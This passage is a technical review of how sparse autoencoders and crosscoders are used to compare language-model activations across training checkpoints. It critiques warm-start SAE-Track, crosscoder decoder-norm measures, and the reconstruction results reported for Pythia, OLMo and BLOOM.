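The SAE's learning rate is easy to overlook, but it can distort comparisons between checkpoints even when dictionary width and L0 are held fixed. Inaba and colleagues tried six learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.005 on the middle layer of each model's last checkpoint. They then used the best rate for every layer and checkpoint of that model, which was 0.002 for the 150-million-parameter model and 0.0005 for the two largest. If early activations need a different rate, some of their SAEs' error will come from poor tuning rather than from the limits of a sparse dictionary. Tuning the rate separately at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint would show whether this matters.

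### New or inherited weights

An SAE can start from random weights at every checkpoint, or from the weights of the SAE trained at the previous one. With random weights, the reconstruction error at one checkpoint doesn't depend on the SAE trained at another. Each SAE can be trained on the same number of tokens, and repeating the run with other seeds shows how much of a difference in error is due to chance. However, this approach takes a lot of compute, and latent 500 at one checkpoint has no relation to latent 500 at the next.

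Starting each SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE weights, called a warm start, saves most of the training and keeps the numbering of the latents. It also removes some noise, because consecutive SAEs don't start from unrelated weights. But each SAE's reconstruction error then depends on the whole sequence of earlier SAEs, which is different for every checkpoint.

A latent can keep the same number across checkpoints but change in meaning. At step 0, one latent in Xu and colleagues' Pythia-410M series responded to the word "firm" in both senses, "solid" and "company". By the end of training, it responded only to companies.

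### SAE-Track and its continuity argument

Xu and colleagues call their warm-start method SAE-Track. They justify it with a theorem that activations change only slightly in one training step. Let $\eta$ be the language model's learning rate and $G$ an upper bound on the length of its gradient. Let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant, meaning that a change of size $\delta$ in the weights moves an activation by at most $L\delta$. Gradient descent changes the weights by $\eta$ times the gradient, so

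$$\lVert x^{(t)} - x^{(t-1)}\rVert \;\le\; L\,\lVert\Theta^{(t)}-\Theta^{(t-1)}\rVert \;\le\; \eta L G$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the weights. For any small $\epsilon$, a learning rate below $\epsilon/(LG)$ keeps the movement below $\epsilon$.

One more step connects this to reconstruction. Write $f$ for the old SAE, and suppose that it is also Lipschitz, with constant $K$. If an activation moves from $x$ to $x'$, the triangle inequality gives

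$$\lVert x'-f(x')\rVert \;\le\; \lVert x-f(x)\rVert + (1+K)\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

So if activations barely move, the old SAE's error barely rises, and a little further training should be enough to bring it back down.

The theorem bounds how far an activation can move in one training step, but most of Pythia's saved checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and SAE-Track uses gaps of 5,000 steps late in training. Over $m$ steps the bound grows to $m\epsilon$. If each step moved an activation by at most 0.1% of its length, the bound would be 100% of its length after 1,000 steps and 500% after 5,000, which would allow the activations at successive checkpoints to be completely different.

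The proof also assumes plain gradient descent. Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia with Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. A small gradient can then produce a large update, so a bound on the gradient no longer bounds the change in the weights. Xu and colleagues don't estimate $L$ or $G$ and acknowledge that real training may deviate from the theorem. The theorem therefore motivates warm starts, but whether they work has to be tested. They worked poorly near one point early in a GPT-2 small run, where almost all activations became nearly parallel and the series of SAEs shifted abruptly.

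### SAE-Track as a reconstruction study

The main experiment uses the residual stream at layer 4 of the deduplicated Pythia-410M. The SAEs are ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty and decoder vectors of length one. The first SAE, at step 0, trained on 300 million tokens and the later ones on far fewer:

| Training steps of Pythia-410M | Gap between checkpoints | Number of SAEs | Tokens per SAE | Total tokens |
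|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 300 million | 300 million |
| 1 to 8 | doubling | 4 | 5 million | 20 million |
| 16 to 512 | doubling | 6 | 15 million | 90 million |
| 1,000 to 23,000 | 1,000 | 23 | 15 million | 345 million |
| 28,000 to 143,000 | 5,000 | 24 | 15 million | 360 million |

The paper's schedule ends at step 138,000, but its results include an SAE for the final checkpoint, so the table includes one too. The whole series uses about 1.1 billion tokens. Training all 58 SAEs from random weights on 300 million tokens each would take 17.4 billion, almost sixteen times as many.

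Xu and colleagues plot the total loss, mean squared error, explained variance and L0 over the training of the first SAE, and again over the rest of the series. They also trained an SAE conventionally on the final checkpoint and compared it with the last SAE in the series. They give no values for these curves in the text, but report that the SAEs in the series behave similarly to conventionally trained ones and converge much faster.

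The comparison at the final checkpoint supports the warm start there, since 15 million additional tokens were enough for the inherited SAE to behave like a conventional one. But this is probably one of the easiest checkpoints for a warm start, because the model changes slowly by then. A warm start is harder between steps 512 and 2,000, where the loss of the smaller Pythia-160M drops steeply. SAE-Track adapts only two SAEs over that interval, using 30 million tokens in total, and Xu and colleagues report no conventional SAE there for comparison.

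The L1 penalty also makes trends across the series hard to interpret, because the penalty weakens as activations grow and L0 can drift from one checkpoint to the next. To measure difficulty with SAE-Track, one would have to repeat the series at several penalty weights, or replace ReLU with TopK and run the series once for each value of $k$.

### How a warm start can create or hide a trend

Suppose a fully trained SAE would leave 20% of the variance unexplained at every checkpoint, so difficulty never changes. Suppose also that every 5 million tokens of training halve the gap between an SAE's current error and this minimum. The inherited SAE starts with a larger gap when the model has changed more since the last checkpoint.

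| Change since previous checkpoint | Error at start | After 5 million tokens | After 15 million tokens | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 22% | 21% | 20.3% | 20% |
| Large | 60% | 40% | 25% | 20% |

With 15 million tokens per checkpoint, this series would show error rising from about 20% to 25% while the model changes quickly, then falling back. The peak would reflect only how far the activations had moved, but it would look like a period in which they are harder to reconstruct. The smaller budget makes this false peak worse. Xu and colleagues gave 5 million tokens only to the checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and 8, where the model has hardly changed, so their unequal budgets may have little effect on the results.

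Accumulated training can also produce a trend in reconstruction error. The series of SAEs has trained on 410 million tokens by step 512, 755 million by step 23,000, and about 1.1 billion by the end. If latents learned at one checkpoint remain useful at the next, later SAEs benefit from more training. Their errors could fall for that reason alone, or stay level even as the activations become harder to reconstruct.

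Dead latents could have the opposite effect and raise error at late checkpoints. Each SAE inherits the dead latents of the one before, and they stay dead unless a change in the activations revives them, so the usable dictionary could shrink along the series. Xu and colleagues leave dead and nearly inactive latents out of their feature analysis.

Training conventional SAEs at steps 512, 2,000, 23,000 and 143,000 would test whether the inherited weights distort the curve. At 300 million tokens each, they would add 1.2 billion tokens, roughly doubling the compute for the series. If their errors match the warm-start errors at equal L0, the inherited weights have not distorted the curve at those four checkpoints.

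### The backward run

Xu and colleagues worried that SAEs trained at early checkpoints might fill the dictionary with early features and leave no room for later ones. To test this, they took the SAE from the final checkpoint and fine-tuned it through successively earlier checkpoints. Features formed and aligned in much the same way as in the forward run, so Xu and colleagues conclude that the forward order alone doesn't explain the result.

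They report two measures for the backward run, and neither is a reconstruction error. The first is a progress measure for each latent. It takes the tokens, in context, that activate the latent most strongly at the final checkpoint (25 in the main analysis) and tracks how similar their activations are to each other, compared with those of random tokens. The simpler form of this measure uses the SAE only to choose the tokens. The rest comes from the language model, which is the same in both runs, so the two runs should agree closely. A second form, computed from the latents' values, depends more on the SAE.

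The other measure is the cosine similarity between a latent's decoder vector at each checkpoint and its vector at the final one. The runs can agree on this measure too even if decoder vectors only drift at random from one SAE to the next, because vectors trained close to the final checkpoint would still resemble the final ones most in either direction. The backward run therefore makes it less likely that early latents block later ones, but it doesn't rule out drift caused by the SAE training itself.

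Measuring error in a backward run would be a very useful test of whether accumulated training causes a downward trend in the forward run. The late SAEs have the most accumulated training in a forward series, and the early ones have the most in a backward series. If accumulated training causes the trend, the backward errors should be lower at early checkpoints and higher at late ones. Agreement between the two runs at equal L0 would count against that explanation. It would not rule out the false peak in the example above, because an SAE trained in either direction must adapt to the same large change with the same small amount of training.

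### Independent autoencoders in *How LLMs Learn*

*How LLMs Learn* (Inaba, Inui and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the bilingual study, trained a separate SAE at each of six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter English–Japanese model, with no inherited weights. The checkpoints were at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240, and the activations came from the twelfth of the model's 24 layers. Each SAE used TopK with $k = 32$ and had 32,768 latents. Each was trained on 132 million tokens, 80% of a 165-million-token sample, and every activation was scaled to length one. The later version covers all layers of five model sizes, from 150 million to 3.7 billion parameters, with 100 million training tokens per SAE.

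This design is close to ideal for comparing reconstruction, since L0, width, text and budget are the same at every checkpoint, but neither version of the paper reports the error at each checkpoint. The first version plots reconstruction loss only for the finished model, where larger values of $k$ and wider dictionaries reduce it, as expected. The later version plots it against the learning rate, also only for final checkpoints. Inaba and colleagues did release the code and weights for the first version's SAEs, so anyone can run them on the matching checkpoints and compute six reconstruction errors at L0 = 32. A full curve of error against L0 would require training new SAEs with other values of $k$.

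In their published results, most latents at steps 10 and 100 activated on seemingly random fragments of both languages. By the middle of training, many responded to a single token or to related words in one language, and later more responded to the same meaning in both. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found clear single-token latents at step 0. The difference could come from the layer, the text, the vocabulary or the type of SAE.

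An SAE can have low reconstruction error even if nobody can interpret its latents. For example, 32 latents with no clear meaning may reconstruct an early checkpoint's activations well, while 32 with clear meanings may reconstruct a late checkpoint's activations poorly.

### One autoencoder for 25 checkpoints

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, also follow latents through training, but with a single SAE trained on the last checkpoint of Pythia-12B. They ran the model on 26,074 exam questions and kept only the final token's activation from each. Their TopK SAE has 512 latents for 5,120-dimensional activations and allows one active latent per question. They chose the settings that gave the most accurate automatic labels, and they report no reconstruction error.

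They then applied this SAE to 25 checkpoints and counted the labelled latents that activated. Fewer than 3% activated during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 19.4 percentage points at step 5,000 and by another 17.5 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 31.8 points between steps 20,000 and 30,000 and rose by 55.9 between steps 30,000 and 40,000. It exceeded 99% at the final checkpoint, which is nearly guaranteed because the labels come from examples that activate each latent at that checkpoint.

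These percentages are weak evidence about reconstruction difficulty. A latent from the last checkpoint may be inactive at an earlier one because the model lacks the concept or represents it in a different direction. With only one latent active per question, a shift in the mean activation could also make the same few latents activate on most questions. Any of these could explain the drop after step 20,000. Training a new SAE at each of steps 20,000 and 30,000 would show whether the activations lost structure or only moved in activation space.

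Two SAEs of the same nominal width can have very different capacities, because some latents may never activate. In the width sweep, SAEs with 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 latents had 32, 54, 120, 170, 211 and 122, respectively, that ever activated during training. Doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 reduced the number of latents in use by 42%. The largest SAE had only about 25 questions per latent, which was probably too little data for it to use its full dictionary.

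### Error settles before directions do

How many tokens an SAE needs depends on what researchers want to compare. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), Liu trained SAEs from different random seeds on the same activations and measured how closely their decoder directions agreed. The measure is the highest cosine similarity between each latent in one dictionary and any latent in the other, averaged over the first dictionary's latents. It has to be compared with chance, because even a random direction will partly match one of thousands of candidates. Two random dictionaries of 32,768 directions in 1,024 dimensions would score about 0.13.

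In a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, where an epoch is one pass through the data. Agreement between the directions learned from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random score. Liu found that error also converged before agreement in Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports cases with limited training in which error appeared to have converged while agreement was still within 1.5% of the random score.

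This is possible because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that the latents that recur across seeds carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction. The other latents matter little individually, but together they cover a subspace that also recurs across seeds. Two SAEs can divide that subspace differently and have similar reconstruction errors.

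Researchers can therefore compare the errors of two checkpoints using far fewer training tokens than they would need to compare their features. They still need enough tokens for the error to settle at both checkpoints, and they can't work out that number for Pythia from the number of epochs needed on a toy model. They can check whether they have used enough by doubling the number of tokens at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint. If doubling lowers the unexplained share by two percentage points at one of them and by nothing at the others, a two-point difference between checkpoints is not evidence of a trend.

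The slow convergence of decoder vectors may also explain some of the drift that Xu and colleagues attribute to changes in the language model. They found that decoder vectors keep turning after a latent's meaning has stabilised, but Liu's results suggest that the vectors may keep turning for a long time even when the activations stay the same. As a control, one could continue training an SAE on one unchanged checkpoint, 15 million tokens at a time, and measure how far its decoder vectors turn. Only movement beyond that amount would be evidence of change in the language model.

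Inherited weights also make agreement between SAEs harder to interpret. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the reported stability of one SAE variant to its runs sharing the same initial weights. Consecutive SAEs in a warm-start series have far more in common, since each starts from the previous one's trained weights. Similar directions at neighbouring checkpoints are therefore weak evidence that the model kept its features.

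Researchers who train a separate SAE at each checkpoint have to match latents between dictionaries. In *Sparse Features Through Time*, a four-week course project from 2024, Inglis tried this with SAEs trained on several checkpoints of Pythia-70M. Inglis found that features could be matched and that simpler ones appeared earlier, but the project's summary gives no reconstruction figures. Two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds don't learn all the same latents, so the match rate between seeds at a single checkpoint is the baseline for a match rate between checkpoints. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) avoids matching by training one crosscoder on many checkpoints at once.

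## Training one crosscoder on many checkpoints

A crosscoder takes a token's activations at several checkpoints and reconstructs all of them from one set of latent values. Latent 500 is therefore the same latent at step 0 and at step 143,000, and researchers don't have to match dictionaries afterwards. However, the reconstruction error at one checkpoint also depends on which other checkpoints share the crosscoder.

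### The equations

Let $x^c$ be the activation of one token at checkpoint $c$. The crosscoder computes

$$z = \sigma\left(\sum_c W_{\mathrm{enc}}^c\,x^c + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{x}^c = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^c\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^c$$

Every checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder weights. The encoder sums the contributions from all checkpoints before it applies the activation function $\sigma$, so there is only one vector $z$ per token. With separate decoders, a latent can point in a different direction at each checkpoint. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues found that most latents require different directions, because their directions before and after about step 1,000 are nearly perpendicular.

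Training minimises a joint loss. With $w_i^c$ for the decoder vector of latent $i$ at checkpoint $c$,

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \lVert x^c - \hat{x}^c\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c\sum_i \Omega\left(z_i\,\lVert w_i^c\rVert\right)$$

Bayazit and colleagues use ReLU for $\sigma$ and an L1 penalty, so $\Omega$ leaves its input unchanged. Ge and colleagues use JumpReLU and a tanh penalty.

The product $z_i\lVert w_i^c\rVert$ is the length of the vector that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction at checkpoint $c$. Dividing a latent's value by $r$ and multiplying all its decoder vectors by $r$ therefore leaves the penalty unchanged. *Learning to Read Out* notes this for a crosscoder on a model's output weights at successive checkpoints.

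A latent can also be absent from some checkpoints if its decoder norm $\lVert w_i^c\rVert$ is zero there. If a feature forms only late in training, its latent still has a nonzero value $z_i$ whenever the late activations contain the feature. With a decoder norm of zero at the early checkpoints, the latent contributes nothing to their reconstructions and adds no penalty there.

### A separate L0 for each checkpoint

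In a plain crosscoder, a latent that is active for a token is active at every checkpoint. It counts towards L0 at step 0 even if it adds almost nothing to the reconstruction there. The single L0 therefore doesn't measure how many latents it took to reconstruct the activations at any one checkpoint.

Ge and colleagues solve this by including the decoder norm in the JumpReLU gate. With $p_i$ for the encoder's output before the gate and $t_i$ for the latent's learned threshold, the value of latent $i$ at checkpoint $c$ is

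$$z_i^c = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } p_i\,\lVert w_i^c\rVert > t_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose $p_i = 2$ and $t_i = 0.5$, and the latent has decoder norms of 0.1, 0.4 and 1 at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint. Multiplying $p_i$ by these norms gives 0.2, 0.8 and 2. Only the last two exceed $t_i$, so the latent is inactive at the early checkpoint and active at the other two. Each checkpoint has its own L0, the number of latents active there.

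This L0 depends on the scale of the activations, because the threshold is the same minimum length for a latent's contribution at every checkpoint. For example, suppose a latent supplies 4% of an activation's length at two checkpoints. If the activations have length 10 at the first and 30 at the second, the contributions have lengths 0.4 and 1.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the latent is active only at the second checkpoint. The first would have a lower L0 and a larger unexplained share, even though the activations have the same structure at both checkpoints.

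Their sparsity penalty includes an extra term that discourages latents from being active on many tokens. If $\omega$ is the approximate share of tokens on which a latent is active at a checkpoint, its penalty is $\omega(1+\omega/\omega_0)$, where $\omega_0$ is a constant. With $\omega_0 = 0.01$, for example, a latent active on 10% of tokens is penalized eleven times as much as it would be without the extra term, and one active on 0.1% is penalized only 1.1 times as much. If some checkpoints have more features that are present on a large share of tokens, this penalty makes those checkpoints' activations harder to reconstruct than an ordinary sparsity penalty would.

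### Thirty-two checkpoints of Pythia

Ge and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints: all 20 from before step 10,000, four between steps 14,000 and 34,000, and eight between steps 47,000 and 143,000. They worked mainly with layer 6 of Pythia-160M and layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B. They trained each crosscoder on 800 million tokens of SlimPajama, although Pythia itself was trained on the Pile. The dictionaries had 6,144 to 98,304 latents for Pythia-160M (8 to 128 per dimension) and 32,768 for Pythia-6.9B (8 per dimension).

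The widest crosscoder has about 4.8 billion encoder and decoder weights, thirty times as many parameters as Pythia-160M. Thirty-two separate SAEs of the same width would have the same total number of weights and process the same number of activations, so a crosscoder saves no computation. It needs more memory at once because its weights for all 32 checkpoints train together.

Their comparison with separate SAEs is the closest thing in the literature to a curve of reconstruction quality over a whole training run. They trained an SAE on each checkpoint with the same settings as the crosscoder, then plotted explained variance and L0 at every checkpoint for the crosscoder and the SAEs. In the text, they give no values for these curves and don't state whether explained variance rises or falls during training. They report that the crosscoder and the SAEs perform comparably at each checkpoint, even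 though each SAE should have an advantage because it reconstructs only one checkpoint. At the final checkpoint, where they compared whole curves of explained variance against L0, the crosscoder was slightly better.

Even if the plots gave exact values, they would not show how reconstruction difficulty changes between checkpoints. The penalty weight was 0.3 throughout, so L0 could vary from one checkpoint to another, and the paper compares full sparsity–error curves only for the final checkpoint.

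Explained variance is also an insensitive measure at this layer, because about 93% of the trained model's variance lies along a single direction, as Delisle and Tan found on their own sample of text. Suppose a crosscoder and an SAE both reconstructed this direction perfectly, but the crosscoder left 30% of the remaining variance unexplained and the SAE left 20%. Their total scores would be about 97.9% and 98.6%. These would look similar on a plot, even though the crosscoder's error outside that direction would be 50% larger.

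Wider dictionaries explained more variance at a given L0, but Ge and colleagues averaged L0 over the checkpoints in this comparison, so the result doesn't show whether early or late checkpoints benefited more. Knowing that would help distinguish checkpoints with too many features for the dictionary from checkpoints whose activations are mostly noise.

They also trained a separate crosscoder with 24,576 latents on each of the twelve layers of Pythia-160M. The crosscoders performed similarly overall but balanced sparsity against error differently, on a plot with L0 marked from 50 to 90 and explained variance from 0.86 to 0.96. Since all layers used the same penalty weight, a layer with higher explained variance may just have had more active latents. The layers differed more clearly in when their latents appeared. In layers 0 and 1, most latents existed at initialisation, while most middle layers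 resembled layer 6, where many formed during training. A trend in reconstruction difficulty found at layer 6 may therefore not hold in the first two layers.

Crosscoders sometimes reconstruct activations less accurately than separate SAEs. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports on crosscoders trained across the layers of one finished model instead of across checkpoints. In four language models, including Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, the standard crosscoder was worse than separate SAEs on every reconstruction measure, with up to about twice the squared error. A redesigned version with factorised weights cut the crosscoder's error by 25–50%. Sharing latents is probably easier between checkpoints than between layers, because neighbouring checkpoints can be almost identical. Even so, anyone who trains a crosscoder on a new set of checkpoints needs to train separate SAEs on some of those checkpoints as a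 control.

### What the decoder norm measures

Ge and colleagues use a feature's decoder norm at each checkpoint as a measure of its strength there. Most features in a random sample followed one of two patterns. Some were present from initialisation, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later steps.

To check this interpretation, they trained linear classifiers on each checkpoint's activations to predict whether a given latent was active. If a feature is strong at a checkpoint, the classifier should make few errors. In a 6,144-latent crosscoder, the correlation between classifier error and decoder norm over the checkpoints averaged −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153 between latents. A linear classifier can compensate for a uniform change in activation length by rescaling its weights, so the correlation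 is evidence that the norm reflects more than the activations' overall scale.

However, the check is partly circular. The crosscoder computes whether a latent is active by adding up encoder outputs from all checkpoints. If a latent's encoder and decoder vectors tend to be long at the same checkpoints, those checkpoints largely determine when it is active. Classifiers trained on activations from those checkpoints would then do well almost by construction.

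Bayazit and colleagues tested the decoder norm against the model's behaviour. For two checkpoints, they use the relative decoder norm

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert w_i^{(2)}\rVert}{\lVert w_i^{(1)}\rVert + \lVert w_i^{(2)}\rVert}$$

which is near 0 for a latent that belongs to the first checkpoint, near 1 for one that belongs to the second, and 0.5 for one that is equally strong at both. On tests of subject–verb agreement, they removed the ten most important latents one at a time and measured the effect on each checkpoint's predictions. In most cases, the rank correlation between $r_i$ and the ratio of the two effects was about 0.7 or higher. For the earliest Pythia pair, it was only 0.32 on one of the tests, though a correlation over ten latents is noisy.

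A feature's decoder norm can change for reasons other than the feature's strength. For example, if all activations double in length, so do the decoder vectors that reconstruct them. Ge and colleagues do not mention rescaling each checkpoint's activations in their list of training settings, although their released code would show whether they did. The drop around step 128 affects many latents at once, as a change of scale would.

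Absolute norms are also hard to compare between latents because of the invariance described above. A latent with norms of 0.2 and 0.4 at two checkpoints is equivalent to one with norms of 2 and 4 and a tenth of the activation value. Only the ratio between checkpoints is unaffected by this rescaling. Ge and colleagues rescale each latent's norms to a maximum of 1 in their plots, but count a latent's lifetime as the number of checkpoints where its unrescaled norm exceeds 0.3. Their finding that most latents last for over 60% of the checkpoints therefore depends on this threshold and on the scale each latent happened to have after training.

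An L1 penalty can push a latent's decoder norm to zero at a checkpoint where the feature is present. Suppose $\lambda = 2$ and a feature, whenever it occurs, has strength 0.8 at an early checkpoint and 3 at a late one. As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty shortens each contribution by up to $\lambda/2 = 1$, so the latent contributes 0 at the early checkpoint and 2 at the late one. Its relative decoder norm is therefore 1, which classifies the feature as exclusive to the late checkpoint even though it already had more than a quarter of its final strength at the early one.

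With JumpReLU, by contrast, a latent becomes inactive at a checkpoint once its contribution there is always below the threshold, and the penalty then stops shortening its decoder vector. Ge and colleagues note that absent latents therefore keep small positive norms.

The exact form of the penalty matters too. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B at step 71,000 and at the final checkpoint, and counted latents with a relative decoder norm below 0.1 or above 0.9 as exclusive to one of the two. With ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the two decoder norms, they found:

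| Penalty weight | L0 | Exclusive to step 71,000 | Exclusive to final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,433 | 13.43% | 0.64% |
| 0.003 | 756 | 0.15% | 0.08% |
| 0.01 | 73 | 0.10% | 0.02% |

At the lowest sparsity weight, 13% of latents seem to disappear in the second half of training. But L0 at that weight is higher than the model's 2,048 dimensions, so the reconstruction isn't usefully sparse. At an L0 of 73, almost every latent is shared by both checkpoints.

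Replacing the sum $n_1 + n_2$ of the two norms with $\sqrt{n_1^2+n_2^2}$, the norm of the two decoder vectors concatenated, left no exclusive latents at any weight. The derivative of the sum with respect to $n_1$ is always 1, so the penalty keeps shortening a decoder vector until it vanishes. The derivative of the square root is $n_1/\sqrt{n_1^2+n_2^2}$, which approaches zero as $n_1$ does. A latent that is even slightly useful at the first checkpoint therefore keeps a nonzero vector there. TopK crosscoders had no exclusive latents either.

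### Pairs and triplets in three models

Bayazit and colleagues trained smaller crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time from Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. They chose checkpoints around large changes in grammatical accuracy or in the similarity of activations. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents and was trained on middle-layer activations from 400 million tokens, with three random seeds. The text came from each model's own training data, or from a similar multilingual mix for BLOOM. Training took about six hours on one A100 GPU for two checkpoints and about twelve hours for three.

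The dictionary width, learning rate, L1 coefficient of 2 and initial decoder norm of 0.08 are the same as in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, a forum post that describes them as defaults that had not been systematically tuned. Different checkpoints and models may need different values, so some of the differences below could come from tuning.

The results are averages over the three seeds, with checkpoints labelled by the number of tokens the model had trained on:

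| Model | Checkpoints | L0 | Dead latents | Cross-entropy increase at each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128M, 1B | 88 | 9 | 0.00, 0.07 |
| Pythia-1B | 1B, 4B | 214 | 1 | 0.05, 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4B, 286B | 190 | 9 | 0.15, 0.48 |
| Pythia-1B | 1B, 4B, 286B | 215 | 19 | 0.03, 0.16, 0.54 |
| OLMo-1B | 2B, 4B | 184 | 0 | 0.08, 0.20 |
| OLMo-1B | 4B, 33B | 227 | 0 | 0.14, 0.21 |
| OLMo-1B | 33B, 3,048B | 182 | 425 | 0.16, 0.35 |
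| OLMo-1B | 4B, 33B, 3,048B | 225 | 101 | 0.12, 0.18, 0.43 |
| BLOOM-1B | 550M, 6B | 211 | 6 | 0.10, 0.20 |
| BLOOM-1B | 6B, 55B | 112 | 8 | 0.14, 0.29 |
| BLOOM-1B | 55B, 341B | 96 | 12 | 0.18, 0.18 |
| BLOOM-1B | 6B, 55B, 341B | 118 | 19 | 0.13, 0.20, 0.22 |

Bayazit and colleagues describe the increases as mostly below 0.2, and 17 of the 27 values are below that. They give increases of about 0.35 for checkpoints far apart in training, but the increases at the final Pythia checkpoint are 0.48 and 0.54.

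They also write that larger gaps between checkpoints lead to more dead latents, which holds for OLMo but not for Pythia. In OLMo, the widest gap left 425 latents dead, or 2.6% of the dictionary. In Pythia, the checkpoints at 4 and 286 billion tokens are much further apart than those at 128 million and 1 billion, but each pair had nine dead latents.

In every row of the table, the earliest checkpoint has the smallest increase in loss or ties for it, and Pythia at 128 million tokens has no increase at all. Bayazit and colleagues attribute these low values to the high original loss of less trained models. A model this early in training has learned so little that even a very poor reconstruction may hardly raise its loss. The low values may therefore be consistent with the paper's remark that very early checkpoints are often hard to reconstruct accurately.

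The increase of 0.00 could therefore result from either an excellent or a useless reconstruction, so it only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that crosscoders remain robust when they include early checkpoints. Explained variance would be more informative, and anyone can compute it because Bayazit and colleagues released the crosscoders.

### The same checkpoint with different partners

Six checkpoints appear in two pairs each, once with an earlier partner and once with a later one. The model, text, width and training budget stay the same, so these cases show how much a crosscoder's score at one checkpoint depends on the other:

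| Checkpoint | Increase with earlier partner | L0 | Increase with later partner | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, 1B tokens | 0.07 | 88 | 0.05 | 214 |
| Pythia-1B, 4B tokens | 0.18 | 214 | 0.15 | 190 |
| OLMo-1B, 4B tokens | 0.20 | 184 | 0.14 | 227 |
| OLMo-1B, 33B tokens | 0.21 | 227 | 0.16 | 182 |
| BLOOM-1B, 6B tokens | 0.20 | 211 | 0.14 | 112 |
| BLOOM-1B, 55B tokens | 0.29 | 112 | 0.18 | 96 |

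The increase is smaller with the later partner in all six cases. In four of them L0 is also lower, so the improvement there can't come from more active latents. The difference is large enough to change how checkpoints compare. BLOOM at 55 billion tokens has an increase of 0.29 with the earlier partner and 0.18 with the later one. The final checkpoint has 0.18, so the 55-billion-token checkpoint looks either much harder to reconstruct than the final one or equally hard, depending on the pair.

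One possible reason is that the later checkpoint's activations help the encoder choose the right latents. Another is that the later checkpoint may share more features with the one being reconstructed, so more of the dictionary is useful to both. Both effects are general properties of joint training, and either can distort a comparison of how hard checkpoints are to reconstruct.

### What the joint loss can hide

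The joint loss adds up squared errors, so checkpoints with larger activations have more weight. Suppose the activations have a variance of 10 at an early checkpoint and 250 at a late one. Lowering the unexplained share by one percentage point reduces the loss by 0.1 at the early checkpoint and by 2.5 at the late one. A change that added 20 points of unexplained variance at the early checkpoint and removed one point at the late one would therefore still lower the joint loss. The early checkpoint would then look hard to reconstruct only because its errors had little weight in the loss.

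A single large direction can have a similar effect. Delisle and Tan trained one crosscoder on two identical copies of Pythia-1.4B's activations and another after doubling the top principal component in one copy. The share of variance left unexplained outside that component rose from 36.6% to 44.5%, although nothing outside it had changed. When they removed the component from both inputs before training, that share fell to 30.5%. Because massive activations grow during training, the inputs to a crosscoder trained on early and late checkpoints may be similarly imbalanced.

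Researchers who compare different models with crosscoders usually rescale the inputs first. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which compares a student model before and after training with its teacher, subtracts each model's mean and divides by a single factor that makes the total variance 1. The loss then gives equal weight to each model's unexplained share of variance. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead scales activations by their median length. A few huge activations hardly affect this median, but a large mean still does.

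Rescaling does not remove the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan trained a crosscoder on step 71,000 and the final checkpoint with a separate scale for each input, only 2% of the 50 most important latents recurred when they trained with another seed. Removing the top component raised this to 93% and lowered the unexplained share of the remaining variance from 35.6% to 28.3%. For comparing checkpoints, it is safest to remove the top component first and then rescale what is left.

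The choice of checkpoints also gives some stages of training more weight than others. Of the 32 checkpoints that Ge and colleagues used, eleven come from steps 0 to 512, the first 0.4% of training. The model hardly changes over the first few steps, so one latent can serve several almost identical sets of activations. The latent's benefit and penalty are both counted once for each of these checkpoints, but it takes up only one place in the dictionary. If places are scarce, features of the untrained model will take up more of them than they would with evenly spaced checkpoints. Adding more early checkpoints could lower the error at step 0 and raise it at step 143,000, even though the activations at both steps stay the same.

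Some latents are active at only some checkpoints, so a crosscoder's nominal width overstates the number of latents available at each one. If a crosscoder has 10,000 latents, of which 4,000 are active at both of its checkpoints, 1,000 only at the early one and 5,000 only at the late one, its usable width is 5,000 at the early checkpoint and 9,000 at the late one. A separate SAE with 10,000 latents could use all of them for one checkpoint. With a checkpoint-specific gate, a study can count the latents that are ever active at each checkpoint, and it should report this number beside L0. The count can be inflated if different latents represent the same concept at different stages of training, which Ge and colleagues saw in rare cases.

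The shared encoder can make a checkpoint look easier to reconstruct than it is. Early in training, a feature may leave a trace in the activations too faint to distinguish from interference, so an SAE trained on an early checkpoint alone would miss it. A crosscoder can detect the feature in the late activations, where it is clear, and add the right faint vector to the early reconstruction. This lowers the early error, but the information about which latents to activate comes from a better-trained model's activations on the same text. Early activations can also help reconstruct late ones. The current token may be easier to identify from an untrained model's activations than from a middle layer of a trained one, which might be why the crosscoder slightly outperformed the separate SAE at the final checkpoint.

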